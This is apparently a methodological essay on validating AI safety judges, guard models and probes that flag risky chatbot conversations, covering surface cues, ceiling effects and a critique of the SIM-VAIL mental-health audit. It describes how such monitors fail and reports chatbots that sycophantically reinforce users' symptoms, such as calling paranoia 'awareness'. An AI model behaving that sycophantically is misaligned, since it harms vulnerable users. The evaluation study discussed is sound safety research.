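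When a cue alone gives a high baseline AUC, an instrument's high AUC on the same set does not show whether it recognises risk or the cue. But a high baseline does not prove that an instrument uses the cue. Turn count separated CoSafe perfectly, yet GPT-4o-mini's AUC was much lower, so it was not simply counting turns.

If a cue only partly separates the groups, researchers can match or reweight the conversations. Suppose 80 of 100 high-risk conversations are long, compared with 20 of 100 low-risk ones, and the rest are short. Length alone then gives an AUC of 0.80. To match the groups, the researchers could keep 20 long and 20 short conversations from each, which would discard 120 of the 200. To reweight them, they could keep every conversation but count each long low-risk one four times and each short low-risk one a quarter of a time. Both groups would then be 80% long, and the AUC for length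 would be 0.50. However, 20 conversations would carry 80% of the low-risk group's weight, which would reduce that group's effective sample size from 100 to about 31 by the usual formula.

CoSafe has no risky conversations with one turn and no negative ones with three, so the two classes can't be compared at equal length. The only remedy is to collect or write new conversations, because reweighting the existing ones can't fill those gaps.

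Researchers who write their own datasets can reduce these cues from the start. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues needed high-stakes messages, where a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, and low-stakes messages, where little depended on it. When they asked GPT-4o for both kinds, it relied too heavily on particular words. They then had it invent pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations that shared a subject area and involved the same kinds of people. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages of similar length in the same tone, language and style, and made them as alike as the situations allowed. The team also trained a word-count classifier and removed the messages that contained the most revealing words.

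Removing every cue is hard, even with this much care. McKenzie and colleagues report that a classifier based on word counts labelled 88.9% of their training data correctly. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. "Whiskers" presumably comes from messages about pets, which suggests that some subjects appeared more often in one group. The team had also dropped ambiguous messages, which makes the two groups easier to separate by any method.

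The researchers then tested whether their probes had learned anything beyond the words. Probes trained on messages of one length, tone or language did about as well on messages of other lengths, tones or languages. On six outside datasets, the best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, and a word-count classifier trained on the same messages did much worse. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the original set, because the telltale words in GPT-4o's messages are unlikely to mark the same groups in medical notes or social media posts. But on posts about mental health, the probes did worse than almost all the language models they were compared with, and the researchers do not know why.

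Paraphrasing is a useful check for existing test sets. The same model should paraphrase both the high-risk and the low-risk conversations, since rewriting only the high-risk ones would give them a recognisable style. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original's risk level, because a model can easily make a veiled disclosure explicit or remove it.

Leaving whole categories out of training is mainly a test for classifiers, because a judge has no training set of this kind. But researchers often revise a judge's prompt after reading its mistakes, and the prompt may end up tailored to the categories those mistakes came from. They can guard against this by setting some categories aside until the prompt is final.

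Results for each category should appear next to the overall AUC, with the number of conversations in each. Small categories give imprecise results. For example, the simple score's AUC of 0.159 on aggregation came from about 40 risky and 40 harmless sessions, and its 95% interval ran from 0.06 to 0.28. The whole interval is below 0.5, so the result still shows that the score tended to rank harmless sessions above risky ones.

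### Cues that also hold in real use

Some surface cues are also related to risk outside the test set. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 real English conversations from WildChat and found 59 in which the content became steadily more harmful. The number of turns alone distinguished these from 59 harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.68. The standard error is about 0.05 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, so the difference from 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Some relationship with length is expected, because a conversation needs several turns to get steadily worse. An instrument that gives longer conversations somewhat higher scores is therefore using real information.

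Many words are also useful evidence of the stakes. Most people who mention an emergency to a chatbot probably have more at stake than someone planning dinner, so a probe should take the word into account without letting it override everything else. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes rated a message as high-stakes because its writer had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in serious situations.

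Removing a cue completely can make a classifier worse. Fomin removed the parts of the model's activations that best identified the source of a prompt, and the probe's performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing the same number of random parts made almost no difference. Some of the information that identified the source apparently also helped identify malicious prompts.

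An AUC on matched conversations should be reported alongside the original one. If the conversations are a representative sample of real traffic, the unmatched AUC estimates how well the instrument will rank conversations in that traffic, including any help from length or wording. The matched AUC shows what the instrument adds beyond the matched cue. If that cue is length, an instrument with an unmatched AUC of 0.70 and a matched one of 0.50 might still be useful, but a company could get most of the benefit by counting turns.

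Relying on a cue is riskier when its meaning can change. In the flight calls that Züfle and colleagues studied, shorter calls tended to be better. They also used recordings of strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes and then rated the conversation. Choosing the longer of two of these conversations as the better one was right 83.2% of the time when one had gone very well and the other badly, and 61.3% of the time on more typical pairs. A judge that had learned to prefer shorter or longer conversations from one collection would have been misled on the other.

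A cue can also be valid only because someone else has already noticed the problem. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect depression from interview transcripts. They gave some models only the participants' answers and others only the interviewer's questions. On 116 Italian interviews, one type of model reached an F1 score of 0.98 from the questions and 0.79 from the answers. The results were less consistent on held-out test data from two English-language sets. On one of these, the same type of model scored only 0.53 from the questions and 0.68 from the answers.

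The questions could work as a cue because they depended on what participants had said. In the English interviews, models relied heavily on questions about whether the person still went to therapy and found it useful, and the second question tends to follow a yes to the first. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), an earlier paper named after one of the English datasets, adds that interviewers often adapt their questions to look for possible symptoms. Such questions would also help predict depression in a real clinic, but a model that relies on them partly repeats the interviewer's suspicion and may miss a patient whose interviewer suspected nothing.

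An instrument that rates users' risk from chatbot conversations could fail in the same way. Chatbots often give out a crisis line number when they detect that someone may be suicidal. An instrument that flagged conversations containing the number would find many at-risk users, in a curated set and in real traffic. It would miss the users who most need a second check, those whose danger the chatbot had failed to detect.

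## How ceiling effects distort a validation result

Even a test set free of surface cues can give a misleading result if the scores, or the statistic that summarizes them, bunch together at the top of their range. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, a term that covers three problems. With a score ceiling, many conversations receive the highest possible score, which hides the differences among them. With a metric ceiling, the validation statistic is so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes better instruments from worse ones. An agreement limit is the highest agreement with human ratings we can expect from a judge, given how often the humans disagree with each other.

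Each problem can occur without the others. A judge that gives every high-risk conversation a 3 and every low-risk one a 2 has an AUC of 1.0, although no conversation received the top score. A judge that gives a 10 to every high-risk conversation and to half of the low-risk ones has a severe score ceiling and an AUC of 0.75. The agreement limit may be well below the top of the scale. In the flight calls that Züfle and colleagues studied, individual raters matched the other raters' choices on task completion 84.2% of the time, so a judge that reached 84% would have had little room to improve.

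A scale with more room at the top can help with a score ceiling, and a harder test set can help with a metric ceiling. Neither helps with an agreement limit, which depends on the human ratings.

### When severe and very severe both score 10

Suppose a rubric defines a score of 10 as "clearly harmful". A chatbot reply that praises a user's crash diet may deserve a 10, and so does one that urges a suicidal user to go ahead. The second reply is far worse, but it can't get a higher score.

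Suppose a judge compares four chatbots by rating six conversations from each. True severity is measured on a scale that matches the judge's up to 10 but has no upper limit. The judge rates severity perfectly up to 10 and gives a 10 to anything more severe.

| Chatbot | Severity | Mean severity | Judge's scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 10.5 | 4, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8.5 |
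| B | 4, 7, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 9.5 | 4, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8.5 |
| C | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9.0 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9.0 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 |

The cap shrinks the difference between A and D from 7.5 points to 5.5. It makes A and B look equal, so if B were an updated version of A, the company would conclude that the update had changed nothing. It also makes C look like the most harmful of the four, even though A and B are both worse on average.

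The cap makes the judge look worse than it is. Across chatbot A's six conversations, the correlation between severity and score is 0.88, even though the judge assessed every conversation correctly. Among the four that scored 10, the correlation is undefined because the scores do not vary.

The problem doesn't show up in some other statistics, and others make the judge look better than it is. If A's conversations were the high-risk group and D's the low-risk group, the AUC would be 0.96 with or without the cap, because the cap only creates ties within the high-risk group. Suppose the judge also scored A's worst conversation ten times to test its consistency. Without a cap, the scores would range from 13 to 19. With the cap, every score would be 10, and the judge would appear perfectly consistent.

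*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes an example of a ceiling effect in a judge model. The paper's method, TraceLift, trains a language model to write reasoning that helps a second model solve problems. Part of the training signal comes from a reward model, which scores outputs for another model to learn from. For comparison, the researchers replaced this reward model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and gave it the same rubric. The scores it gave averaged 0.990 out of 1. If it scored in whole points out of ten, at least nine in ten samples must have received full marks.

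The training method learns by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same problem, so near-identical scores provided little training signal. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the base model solved 68.9%, the model trained with the specialised reward model solved 72.6%, and the model trained with the judge solved 67.1%. The judge-trained model solved only three fewer problems than the base model, so the judge may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

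Both instruments used the same rubric, so the scale's wording cannot be the whole explanation. The specialised reward model had learned to detect small differences by training on sound and deliberately damaged reasoning about the same problems. Adding a level above "clearly harmful" might therefore do little for a judge that already gives nearly everything the top score.

### The 15% rule for questionnaires

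Health researchers have a rule of thumb that a questionnaire has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score, and a floor effect if more than 15% get the lowest. They often cite Terwee, Bot and colleagues (2007), in *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires*, who based their criteria on existing guidelines and consensus within their own group. Comuth, Lauridsen and colleagues (2018), in *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, trace the figure to McHorney and Tarlov, who advised against using a questionnaire if more than 15% of people start at either extreme.

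A score can pass this rule and still have a ceiling effect. Comuth and colleagues' questionnaire measures satisfaction with blood-thinning treatment on a scale from 15 to 75. Only 10.3% of their 232 patients scored 75, so the total score passed. But measurement error alone could change a patient's score by almost six points, and 43.1% of patients scored above 69. If one of those patients became more satisfied, the questionnaire could not reliably show it. For a judge whose scores vary by a point between runs, the equivalent check would be to count the 9s along with the 10s.

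Researchers still use the rule. Igusa, Uchida and colleagues (2026) applied it to 290 older patients with spinal fractures in *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* and found no ceiling or floor effect. But they noted that the patients' cognitive scores were already fairly high on admission, which left limited room for improvement.

The share of people with the highest or lowest possible score also depends on who is in the sample. Puthucheary, Gensichen and colleagues (2020), in *Implications for post critical illness trial design*, followed 159 people who had survived sepsis. Two years after intensive care, 10% had the lowest possible score for physical function on a widely used health survey, which passes the rule. Among the 76 with lasting impairment, the share was 21%, which fails it. Both figures count the same 16 patients,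 and only the sample size differs. The researchers defined the impaired group by changes in the survey's overall physical score, so it was likely to contain the lowest scorers.

A curated set takes this kind of selection much further. If half the conversations deserve a 10, a perfect judge will give those conversations a 10. The 15% rule would reject that judge and accept one that gave the same conversations a 7. A large share of top scores in such a set may simply mean that the judge and the researchers agree on which conversations are extreme.

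In real traffic, the rule can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a judge scores 100,000 conversations and gives 200 of them a 10, which is 0.2% and far below the limit. If the safety team has time to read only 50, the scores don't help it choose which 50 of the 200 to read.

Ayasse and Bocell (2025) point out in *Does Our Instrument Include the Right Response Options?* that the field has no agreed threshold for when a ceiling becomes a problem. They simulated 500 people answering questionnaires, some with response options that covered the full range of severity and some without. The bias in the total scores depended on the share of people choosing the top option, the number of options per question, and the number of skewed questions. When a judge returns only a single rating, there are no other questions to separate two conversations that both receive the top rating.

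A more direct check is to collect the conversations that scored 10 and ask clinicians, without showing them the scores, whether some are clearly worse than others. If the clinicians agree on which ones, the ceiling is hiding a difference that matters. If they see little difference, the ceiling has removed little useful information, whatever percentage of the set scored 10.

### Two guard models with nearly the same AUC

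A metric ceiling hides differences between instruments. Mishra and colleagues provide an example in their tests of two guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. They used small versions of Llama Guard 3, from Meta, and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Neither had been trained on their data.

The first test used the paraphrased version of CRA-Bench with five types of risk. The second used 750 risky conversations from CoSafe, which the researchers describe as human-written attacks, and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT. All 972 conversations had three user turns. The table gives the AUCs with their 95% intervals.

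| Guard model | Synthetic sessions | Human-written conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.996 (0.984 to 1.000) | 0.695 (0.643 to 0.741) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.992 (0.979 to 1.000) | 0.997 (0.989 to 1.000) |

The synthetic result gave no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard, and perhaps a slight reason to prefer Llama Guard 3. But on the human-written conversations, Llama Guard 3 ranked about three in ten pairs wrongly, and Qwen3Guard almost none.

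The tiny difference between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 on the synthetic sessions did not have a consistent direction. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 1.000 within each of the five types of risk, while Llama Guard 3 had 0.979 on fragmentation and 1.000 on the other four. Qwen3Guard's overall AUC was slightly lower only because of pairs of sessions from two different types.

The researchers' own classifier did better than Llama Guard 3 on the human-written set. They report two scores for it, 0.919 and 0.929, which the tables show belong to two versions. The second version was trained with an extra penalty to stop it from relying on features specific to one type of risk. The two versions' intervals overlap heavily, so the test does not show that the second is better. The synthetic sessions had suggested that Llama Guard 3 was the better classifier, since the first version scored below it on all five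 types of risk.

The reason the guard models differed so much is less clear. The difference in source between the risky and harmless conversations may have helped Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 had access to the same cue and still did badly, so its near-perfect synthetic result clearly did not carry over. But some of its apparent mistakes may have been reasonable, because CoSafe's labels record that the user's requests escalated. If the chatbot refused them, a guard model that rated the whole exchange as safe might have been right.

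Another figure casts doubt on Qwen3Guard's AUC of 0.997. At the threshold that catches 90% of the risky conversations, the researchers report a false-positive rate of 1.000, meaning it also flags every harmless conversation. If no stricter threshold could catch 90%, the AUC could be at most 0.95, so the two figures cannot both describe the same set of scores. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

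Differences between AUCs near 1 can matter in practice. An instrument with an AUC of 0.995 ranks half as many pairs wrongly as one with an AUC of 0.990. But detecting that difference would take about 2,300 high-risk and 2,300 low-risk conversations for each instrument, by the same method that gave Hanley and McNeil 176 cases of each kind for comparing 0.825 with 0.90. The synthetic test had about 200 conversations of each kind.

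Wrong labels lower the highest AUC a good instrument can reach. Suppose that 2% of the conversations in each group really belong in the other and are otherwise typical. An instrument that separated risky from harmless conversations perfectly would have an expected AUC of 0.98. If another instrument scored 0.995 on a large set like this, it would most likely have reproduced some of the labelling mistakes. This could happen when the same model or a closely related one supplied the labels.

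### What a perfect result leaves open

When every high-risk conversation scores above every low-risk one, the usual measures of uncertainty stop working. The Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap also fails, because every resample is perfectly separated too and so has an AUC of 1. The bootstrap interval is therefore 1.000 to 1.000, however few conversations there are.

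The share of high-risk conversations missed is a more realistic measure of a judge's performance. If a judge catches 20 of 20 high-risk conversations, it matters that the team fixed the threshold beforehand, because even a poor judge will catch all 20 if the team sets the threshold just below the lowest high-risk score.

If the judge's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. A judge that misses one case in ten would still have a 12% chance of a perfect result. The chance falls to 5% when

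m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A judge with a miss rate above 13.9% would have caught all 20 less than 5% of the time, so 13.9% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The table gives the corresponding bounds for larger groups.

| High-risk conversations, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger groups, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same answer. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval is wider, with an upper end of 16.8% for 20 conversations.

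A similar argument gives a lower bound for the AUC. Suppose there are also 20 low-risk conversations, and the researcher randomly pairs each high-risk conversation with a different low-risk one. The 20 pairs share no conversations, so they are independent, and the high-risk conversation scores higher in all of them. The true AUC could therefore be as low as 0.861. This bound is cautious because it uses only 20 of the 400 possible pairs, but it is more informative than an interval of zero width.

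Mishra and colleagues report several intervals of zero width. On the 240 test sessions of the original CRA-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had an AUC of 1.000 (interval 1.000 to 1.000) and a false-positive rate of 0 (interval 0 to 0). The researchers chose its threshold on separate sessions, so the calculation above applies to the 120 harmless test sessions. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.5%, and the true AUC as low as 0.975.

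Even these bounds are probably too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the sessions were independent, but the researchers built all of them from 75 templates. The bounds also apply only to conversations like the ones in the test, so a perfect result on explicit threats gives no bound for veiled disclosures.

### How RewardBench 2 made room at the top

Researchers have already had to replace one test of reward models, the original RewardBench from 2024, because it had become too easy. The test gives a reward model a better and a worse reply to each prompt and measures how often the model scores the better one higher. Like the AUC, the result is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and guessing would give about 50%.

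By March 2026, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) described performance on RewardBench as close to saturation, but used the benchmark anyway because it was still popular. Frick, Li and colleagues had already found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the models guided a chatbot's training. Choosing the highest scorer could therefore be worse than choosing at random among the leaders.

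*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts were previously unreleased questions from real users. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

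Part of that drop comes from comparing the correct reply with three wrong replies instead of one. A reward model that ranks the correct reply above any one wrong reply 95% of the time would rank it above all three only 0.95³ = 86% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. In practice, a model that misjudges the correct reply will often rank it below several wrong ones at once, so the extra comparisons probably lower accuracy by less than this. The new prompts and wrong answers would account for the rest of the drop.

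Scores on the original may have become less informative partly because developers had tuned their models to the test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely related for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning. New prompts help only until developers tune to those as well.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the new scores predicted how well reward models performed in two uses. First, they had a chatbot write 16 answers to each question and had each of 113 reward models choose the best. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. The scores predicted much less when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a chatbot. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they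 came from the same family as the chatbot and had been trained on similar prompts. A test can therefore separate instruments clearly even when the difference it measures has little effect in a particular use.

The best model in the original RewardBench 2 results averaged 84.1%. A year later, that was still the second-best score in the comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026). Judges based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 65% in that comparison, but both models were about two years old by then, and newer ones may be much closer to the top.

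An average of 84.1% also hides large differences between areas. The same model scored 66.3% on following precise instructions but 96.7% on safety. The highest safety score among the 21 leading models was 96.9%, from a model that ranked fifteenth overall. With 450 safety prompts, those two safety scores differ by about one prompt. Anyone choosing a reward model for safety would have found the top safety scores close together as soon as the test was released.

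## SIM-VAIL: one judge, an AUC of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.49

Weilnhammer and colleagues built the SIM-VAIL framework to audit chatbots in mental-health conversations. Its judge had a median AUC of 0.98 on replies written to be extreme, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with doctors' ratings of a broader sample of exchanges. Both results can be right, because the tests used different material and addressed different questions. In both tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one exchange at a time, whereas most of the study's conclusions rest on Claude Opus 4.5's scores for whole conversations.

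### What the framework does

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of a *Nature Medicine* article, describes the failure that SIM-VAIL tests for, a loop in which a chatbot's seemingly supportive replies strengthen the user's problem. For example, someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a surface is contaminated, the chatbot says it is safe, and the brief relief leads the person to ask again.

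The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as permission for a risky plan or agreement that their symptoms are nothing to worry about, to create 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. The conversations had a median of eight turns and a maximum of ten.

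Opus then scored each whole conversation, and Sonnet scored each turn separately, given only that turn's user message and reply. The rubric has 39 dimensions, each rated from 1 to 10. Three psychiatrists on the team had chosen 13 of them in advance as relevant to mental health. One is overall concerning behaviour, one is therapeutic quality (where a high score is good), and the other 11 are specific problems such as sycophancy, stigma and enabling self-harm.

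### The separation test

The separation test used the Grok-4 replies described earlier. For each of the 13 dimensions, Grok-4 answered the first user message of every conversation twice, once to score 1 and once to score 10. The researchers chose Grok-4 because it had the weakest safeguards of the nine chatbots. If no replies were missing, there were 810 low and 810 high replies per dimension, or 21,060 in all. Sonnet scored them, and the median AUC across the dimensions was 0.98.

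This material consists of single replies to opening messages, although the preprint's results section calls it "curated conversations with known high and low ground truth risk ratings". The ratings were known only in the sense that Grok-4 had followed the same descriptions that the judge used, which is circular.

The difference between a reply and a conversation matters because the study found that concerning behaviour tended to build up over several turns, most steeply with simulated users in mania or psychosis. A judge could rate a blatantly concerning reply correctly and still misjudge a conversation that goes wrong gradually.

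The test did not include Opus either. Opus's score for a conversation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the average of Sonnet's scores for its turns, so the two models broadly agree on which conversations were worse. But this doesn't show how well Opus would separate known groups.

The researchers also report a median Cohen's *d* of 5.05, meaning the average scores of the high and low replies were about five standard deviations apart. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, this gap would give an AUC above 0.999. The lower median AUC of 0.98 suggests that a few replies received scores typical of the other group, although the two medians may come from different dimensions.

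Grok-4 may have failed to write some of the harmful replies. Suppose every low reply scored 1, and 96% of the high replies scored 10, but the other 4% were harmless and also scored 1. The AUC would be 0.96 + 0.04/2 = 0.98, and *d* would be almost 7. A little scatter among the other scores would bring *d* down towards 5. In that case the judge would have made no mistakes, and the AUC would be below 1 only because Grok-4 wrote some harmless replies where it should have written harmful ones.

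A larger limitation, as the four-level calculation showed, is that a test of the extremes does not show how the judge scores conversations in between. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer notes that the rubric does not define the scores from 2 to 9. The researchers replied that 72.7% of the conversation scores for concerning behaviour fell in that range.

### Reading the 13-by-13 table

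The judge scored every reply on all 13 dimensions, not only the one that Grok-4 had been asked to vary. This gives a 13-by-13 table of AUCs, with a row for each dimension the replies were written to vary and a column for each dimension the judge scored. The median AUC on the diagonal, where row and column match, is 0.98. Up to six of those 13 AUCs could be well below 0.98 without changing the median, so the median doesn't show how low the weakest ones are.

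The other 156 values are evidence about discriminant validity, because they show whether a change in one behaviour also changes the scores for others. The example below uses invented numbers for three of the dimensions.

| Replies written to vary in | Scored on sycophancy | Scored on stigma | Scored on therapeutic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Stigma | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
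| Therapeutic quality | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the judge's stigma scores barely distinguish flattering replies from plain ones, as we would hope, since flattering someone doesn't shame them. The 0.10 means that the flattering replies usually scored lower on therapeutic quality, which also makes sense. If the judge responded only to how bad a reply was overall, the first row would read 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02. The diagonal would look just as good, even though all 13 scores would measure the same thing.

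A high value off the diagonal could mean that the judge confuses two behaviours or that the replies contain both. Grok-4, asked for the most sycophantic reply possible, may also have endorsed a dangerous plan, and an accurate judge would then raise both scores. Distinguishing these explanations would require people to rate the same replies, or replies that vary in one behaviour while the others stay fixed.

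Overlap is a concern in SIM-VAIL because the 13 scores moved together in the main conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. One combination, running from good therapeutic quality to concerning behaviour, accounted for 62.4% of the variation, and the next accounted for 8.5%. Harmful behaviours may occur together, but a halo effect like the one Sunkavalli found in essay grading would produce the same pattern.

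To further check whether the judge registers specific behaviours, the researchers placed the replies on a map formed by those two gradients. They then compared the direction each instruction moved the replies with the direction associated with the corresponding dimension in the main conversations. The median cosine similarity was 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This is good evidence that the instructed behaviours resembled the naturally occurring ones, but weaker evidence that the judge can tell different behaviours apart, because it could confuse two that lie in similar directions and still produce a high similarity.

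### Twenty-seven doctors

The first version of the study relied on one psychiatrist to check the judge. The journal's editors asked for several experts, and a reviewer found the conclusions unpersuasive without more human validation. In response, the researchers recruited 27 doctors, 24 in Britain and three in the United States, and checked their medical licences. Six said they were family doctors, three were general doctors and one was an anaesthetist. Most of the others gave no specialty, and none was listed as a psychiatrist.

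The doctors rated 375 turns, each made up of one simulated user message and the chatbot's reply. They scored the reply from 1 ("safe and appropriate") to 10 ("clearly harmful") without knowing which chatbot had written it or how the judge had scored it. Their instructions listed much the same problems as the rubric and gave two worked examples. In one, a user feels watched by a man in a white van, and the chatbot says that this is awareness and not paranoia.

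The researchers dropped three ratings without a valid participant number, leaving 488. Most turns had only one rating, but 104 had ratings from at least two doctors. The rank correlation was 0.49 between a doctor's ratings and Sonnet's scores, and 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same turn.

Before calculating these correlations, the researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating from their scores, so that differences in overall strictness would not count as disagreement. The correlations therefore measure agreement on which replies are worse than others, but not whether a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from a doctor.

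The researchers also report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.31 between doctors. The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated, rather than from differences between raters or random error. The version used here, ICC(2,1), counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If one doctor rates three replies 2, 4 and 6, and another rates them 4, 6 and 8, their correlation is 1 but their ICC(2,1) is 0.67.

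By either measure, the doctors disagreed a lot. They may have had little psychiatric experience, and they saw each exchange without the conversation around it. Praise for a user's energy can look harmless to someone who hasn't read that the user stopped sleeping four days ago. Sonnet also saw each exchange without its context, so the comparison is fair, but it tests only the scoring of isolated exchanges.

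### Correcting for the doctors' disagreement

A judge's correlation with inconsistent raters understates how well the judge does. If each doctor's rating is a shared view of the reply plus that doctor's own random error, the correlation of 0.41 between two doctors means that the shared view accounts for 41% of the variation in each doctor's ratings. A judge that matched the shared view perfectly would then correlate at √0.41 = 0.64 with a single doctor, which is the agreement limit.

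The standard correction, usually credited to the psychologist Charles Spearman, divides the observed correlation by that limit:

corrected correlation = 0.49 / √0.41 = 0.77

This estimates how strongly the judge's scores would correlate with the average scores of a very large panel of similar doctors. Using the ICC instead of the correlation gives 0.49 / √0.31 = 0.88. The first figure is more appropriate because the ICC is lowered by differences in strictness, which the researchers had already removed from the 0.49.

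In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers compare the judge's 0.49 with the doctors' 0.41, which they call the "human reliability ceiling". A perfect judge would reach 0.64, so 0.41 isn't a ceiling. But the comparison supports their claim that the judge ranks replies at least as reliably as an individual doctor. On the same assumptions, a single doctor's ratings would correlate at 0.64 with the panel's average, compared with 0.77 for the judge's.

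These figures are easier to compare with an AUC as shares of pairs. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the judge and a doctor would agree on which of two random turns was worse about 67% of the time. Two doctors would agree 64% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with a doctor 73% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The judge comes fairly close to the best possible result with these raters, but even 73% is far below the 98% the judge reached on replies written to be as different as possible.

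The correction assumes that the judge has no random error of its own and that everyone's errors are independent. If the judge does have random error, its underlying agreement with the doctors is higher than 0.77. If the judge and the doctors make the same mistakes, perhaps because both were told to look for the same warning signs, the corrected figure overstates how well the judge measures actual risk.

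The estimate is also imprecise. With 104 doubly rated turns, the 95% interval for the correlation between doctors runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. Dividing 0.49 by the square roots of those values gives a range from 0.66 to 1. The interval for doctors also includes 0.49, the judge's correlation with them, so the study does not establish that the judge agrees with doctors better than doctors agree with each other.

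### Even sampling and band averages

The researchers sampled the 375 turns from all ten levels of Sonnet's scores, so that the doctors would see the full range. This was sensible, because a random sample might have contained few of the worst replies. But sampling this way also tends to raise correlations, because the items vary more.

The size of the effect depends on how Sonnet's scores were distributed across all the turns. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.9. If the standard deviation across all the turns was 2.0, and the doctors' ratings rise steadily with the judge's scores, with the same scatter throughout, the sample correlation of 0.49 would correspond to about 0.36 in the full set. The correlation between doctors would also fall, from 0.41 to 0.33, and the corrected correlation from 0.77 to 0.64. The judge would still do slightly better than a second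 doctor, but its scores would follow the doctors' shared view less closely than in the published sample.

The researchers also sorted the judge's scores into five bands (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10) and averaged the doctors' ratings within each. The rank correlation between the bands and the averages was 1, which means only that each band's average was higher than the one before. That is easy to achieve with about 98 ratings per band. At a correlation of 0.49, the averages would be in order about 99% of the time, and even at 0.3, about three-quarters of the time.

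Averaging hides disagreement over individual replies because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. When the researchers took the turns that two doctors had rated, grouped them into fifths by one doctor's score and averaged the other doctor's scores in each group, the rank correlation was again 1, even though the doctors' individual ratings had a correlation of 0.41. For individual turns, knowing the judge's score narrows the spread of doctors' ratings by only about 13%, since √(1 − 0.49²) = 0.87.

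Band averages are still useful because they show that doctors' ratings kept rising across the middle of the scale, where the separation test had no replies. If the judge had reacted only to blatant harm, the averages would probably have been flat in the lower bands.

### One psychiatrist and whole conversations

The only human check on whole conversations was by a psychiatrist, who rated 270 of them (the third of three runs for each combination of user and chatbot). These ratings had an ICC of 0.73 with the automated scores. That is much stronger agreement than the doctors showed, but the psychiatrist was Weilnhammer, the study's first author, who had also helped choose the 13 dimensions.

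The better result has at least three possible explanations. A whole conversation gives a rater more evidence than a single exchange, a psychiatrist may recognise the problems more consistently than a general doctor, and someone who worked on the rubric is likely to apply it as intended. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody outside the team rated whole conversations.

The researchers describe the 0.73 as strong absolute agreement, but they used ICC(3,1), which in its usual form ignores a constant difference between raters. It would be 1 for the two doctors who gave three replies ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 4, 6, 8 respectively, even though their ratings always differ by 2. The 0.73 is therefore better evidence for the order of the conversations and the relative distances between them than for the scores themselves.

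Whole-conversation scores were also too close to the bottom of the scale to show further improvement in the safest chatbots. The least concerning chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1. If that is the average of whole-number scores for its 90 conversations, they add up to 92, so at most two conversations scored above 1 and none scored above 3. A safer successor could hardly average lower. This doesn't affect the comparison with Grok 4, but it makes SIM-VAIL's overall score a poor way to choose between two very safe chatbots.

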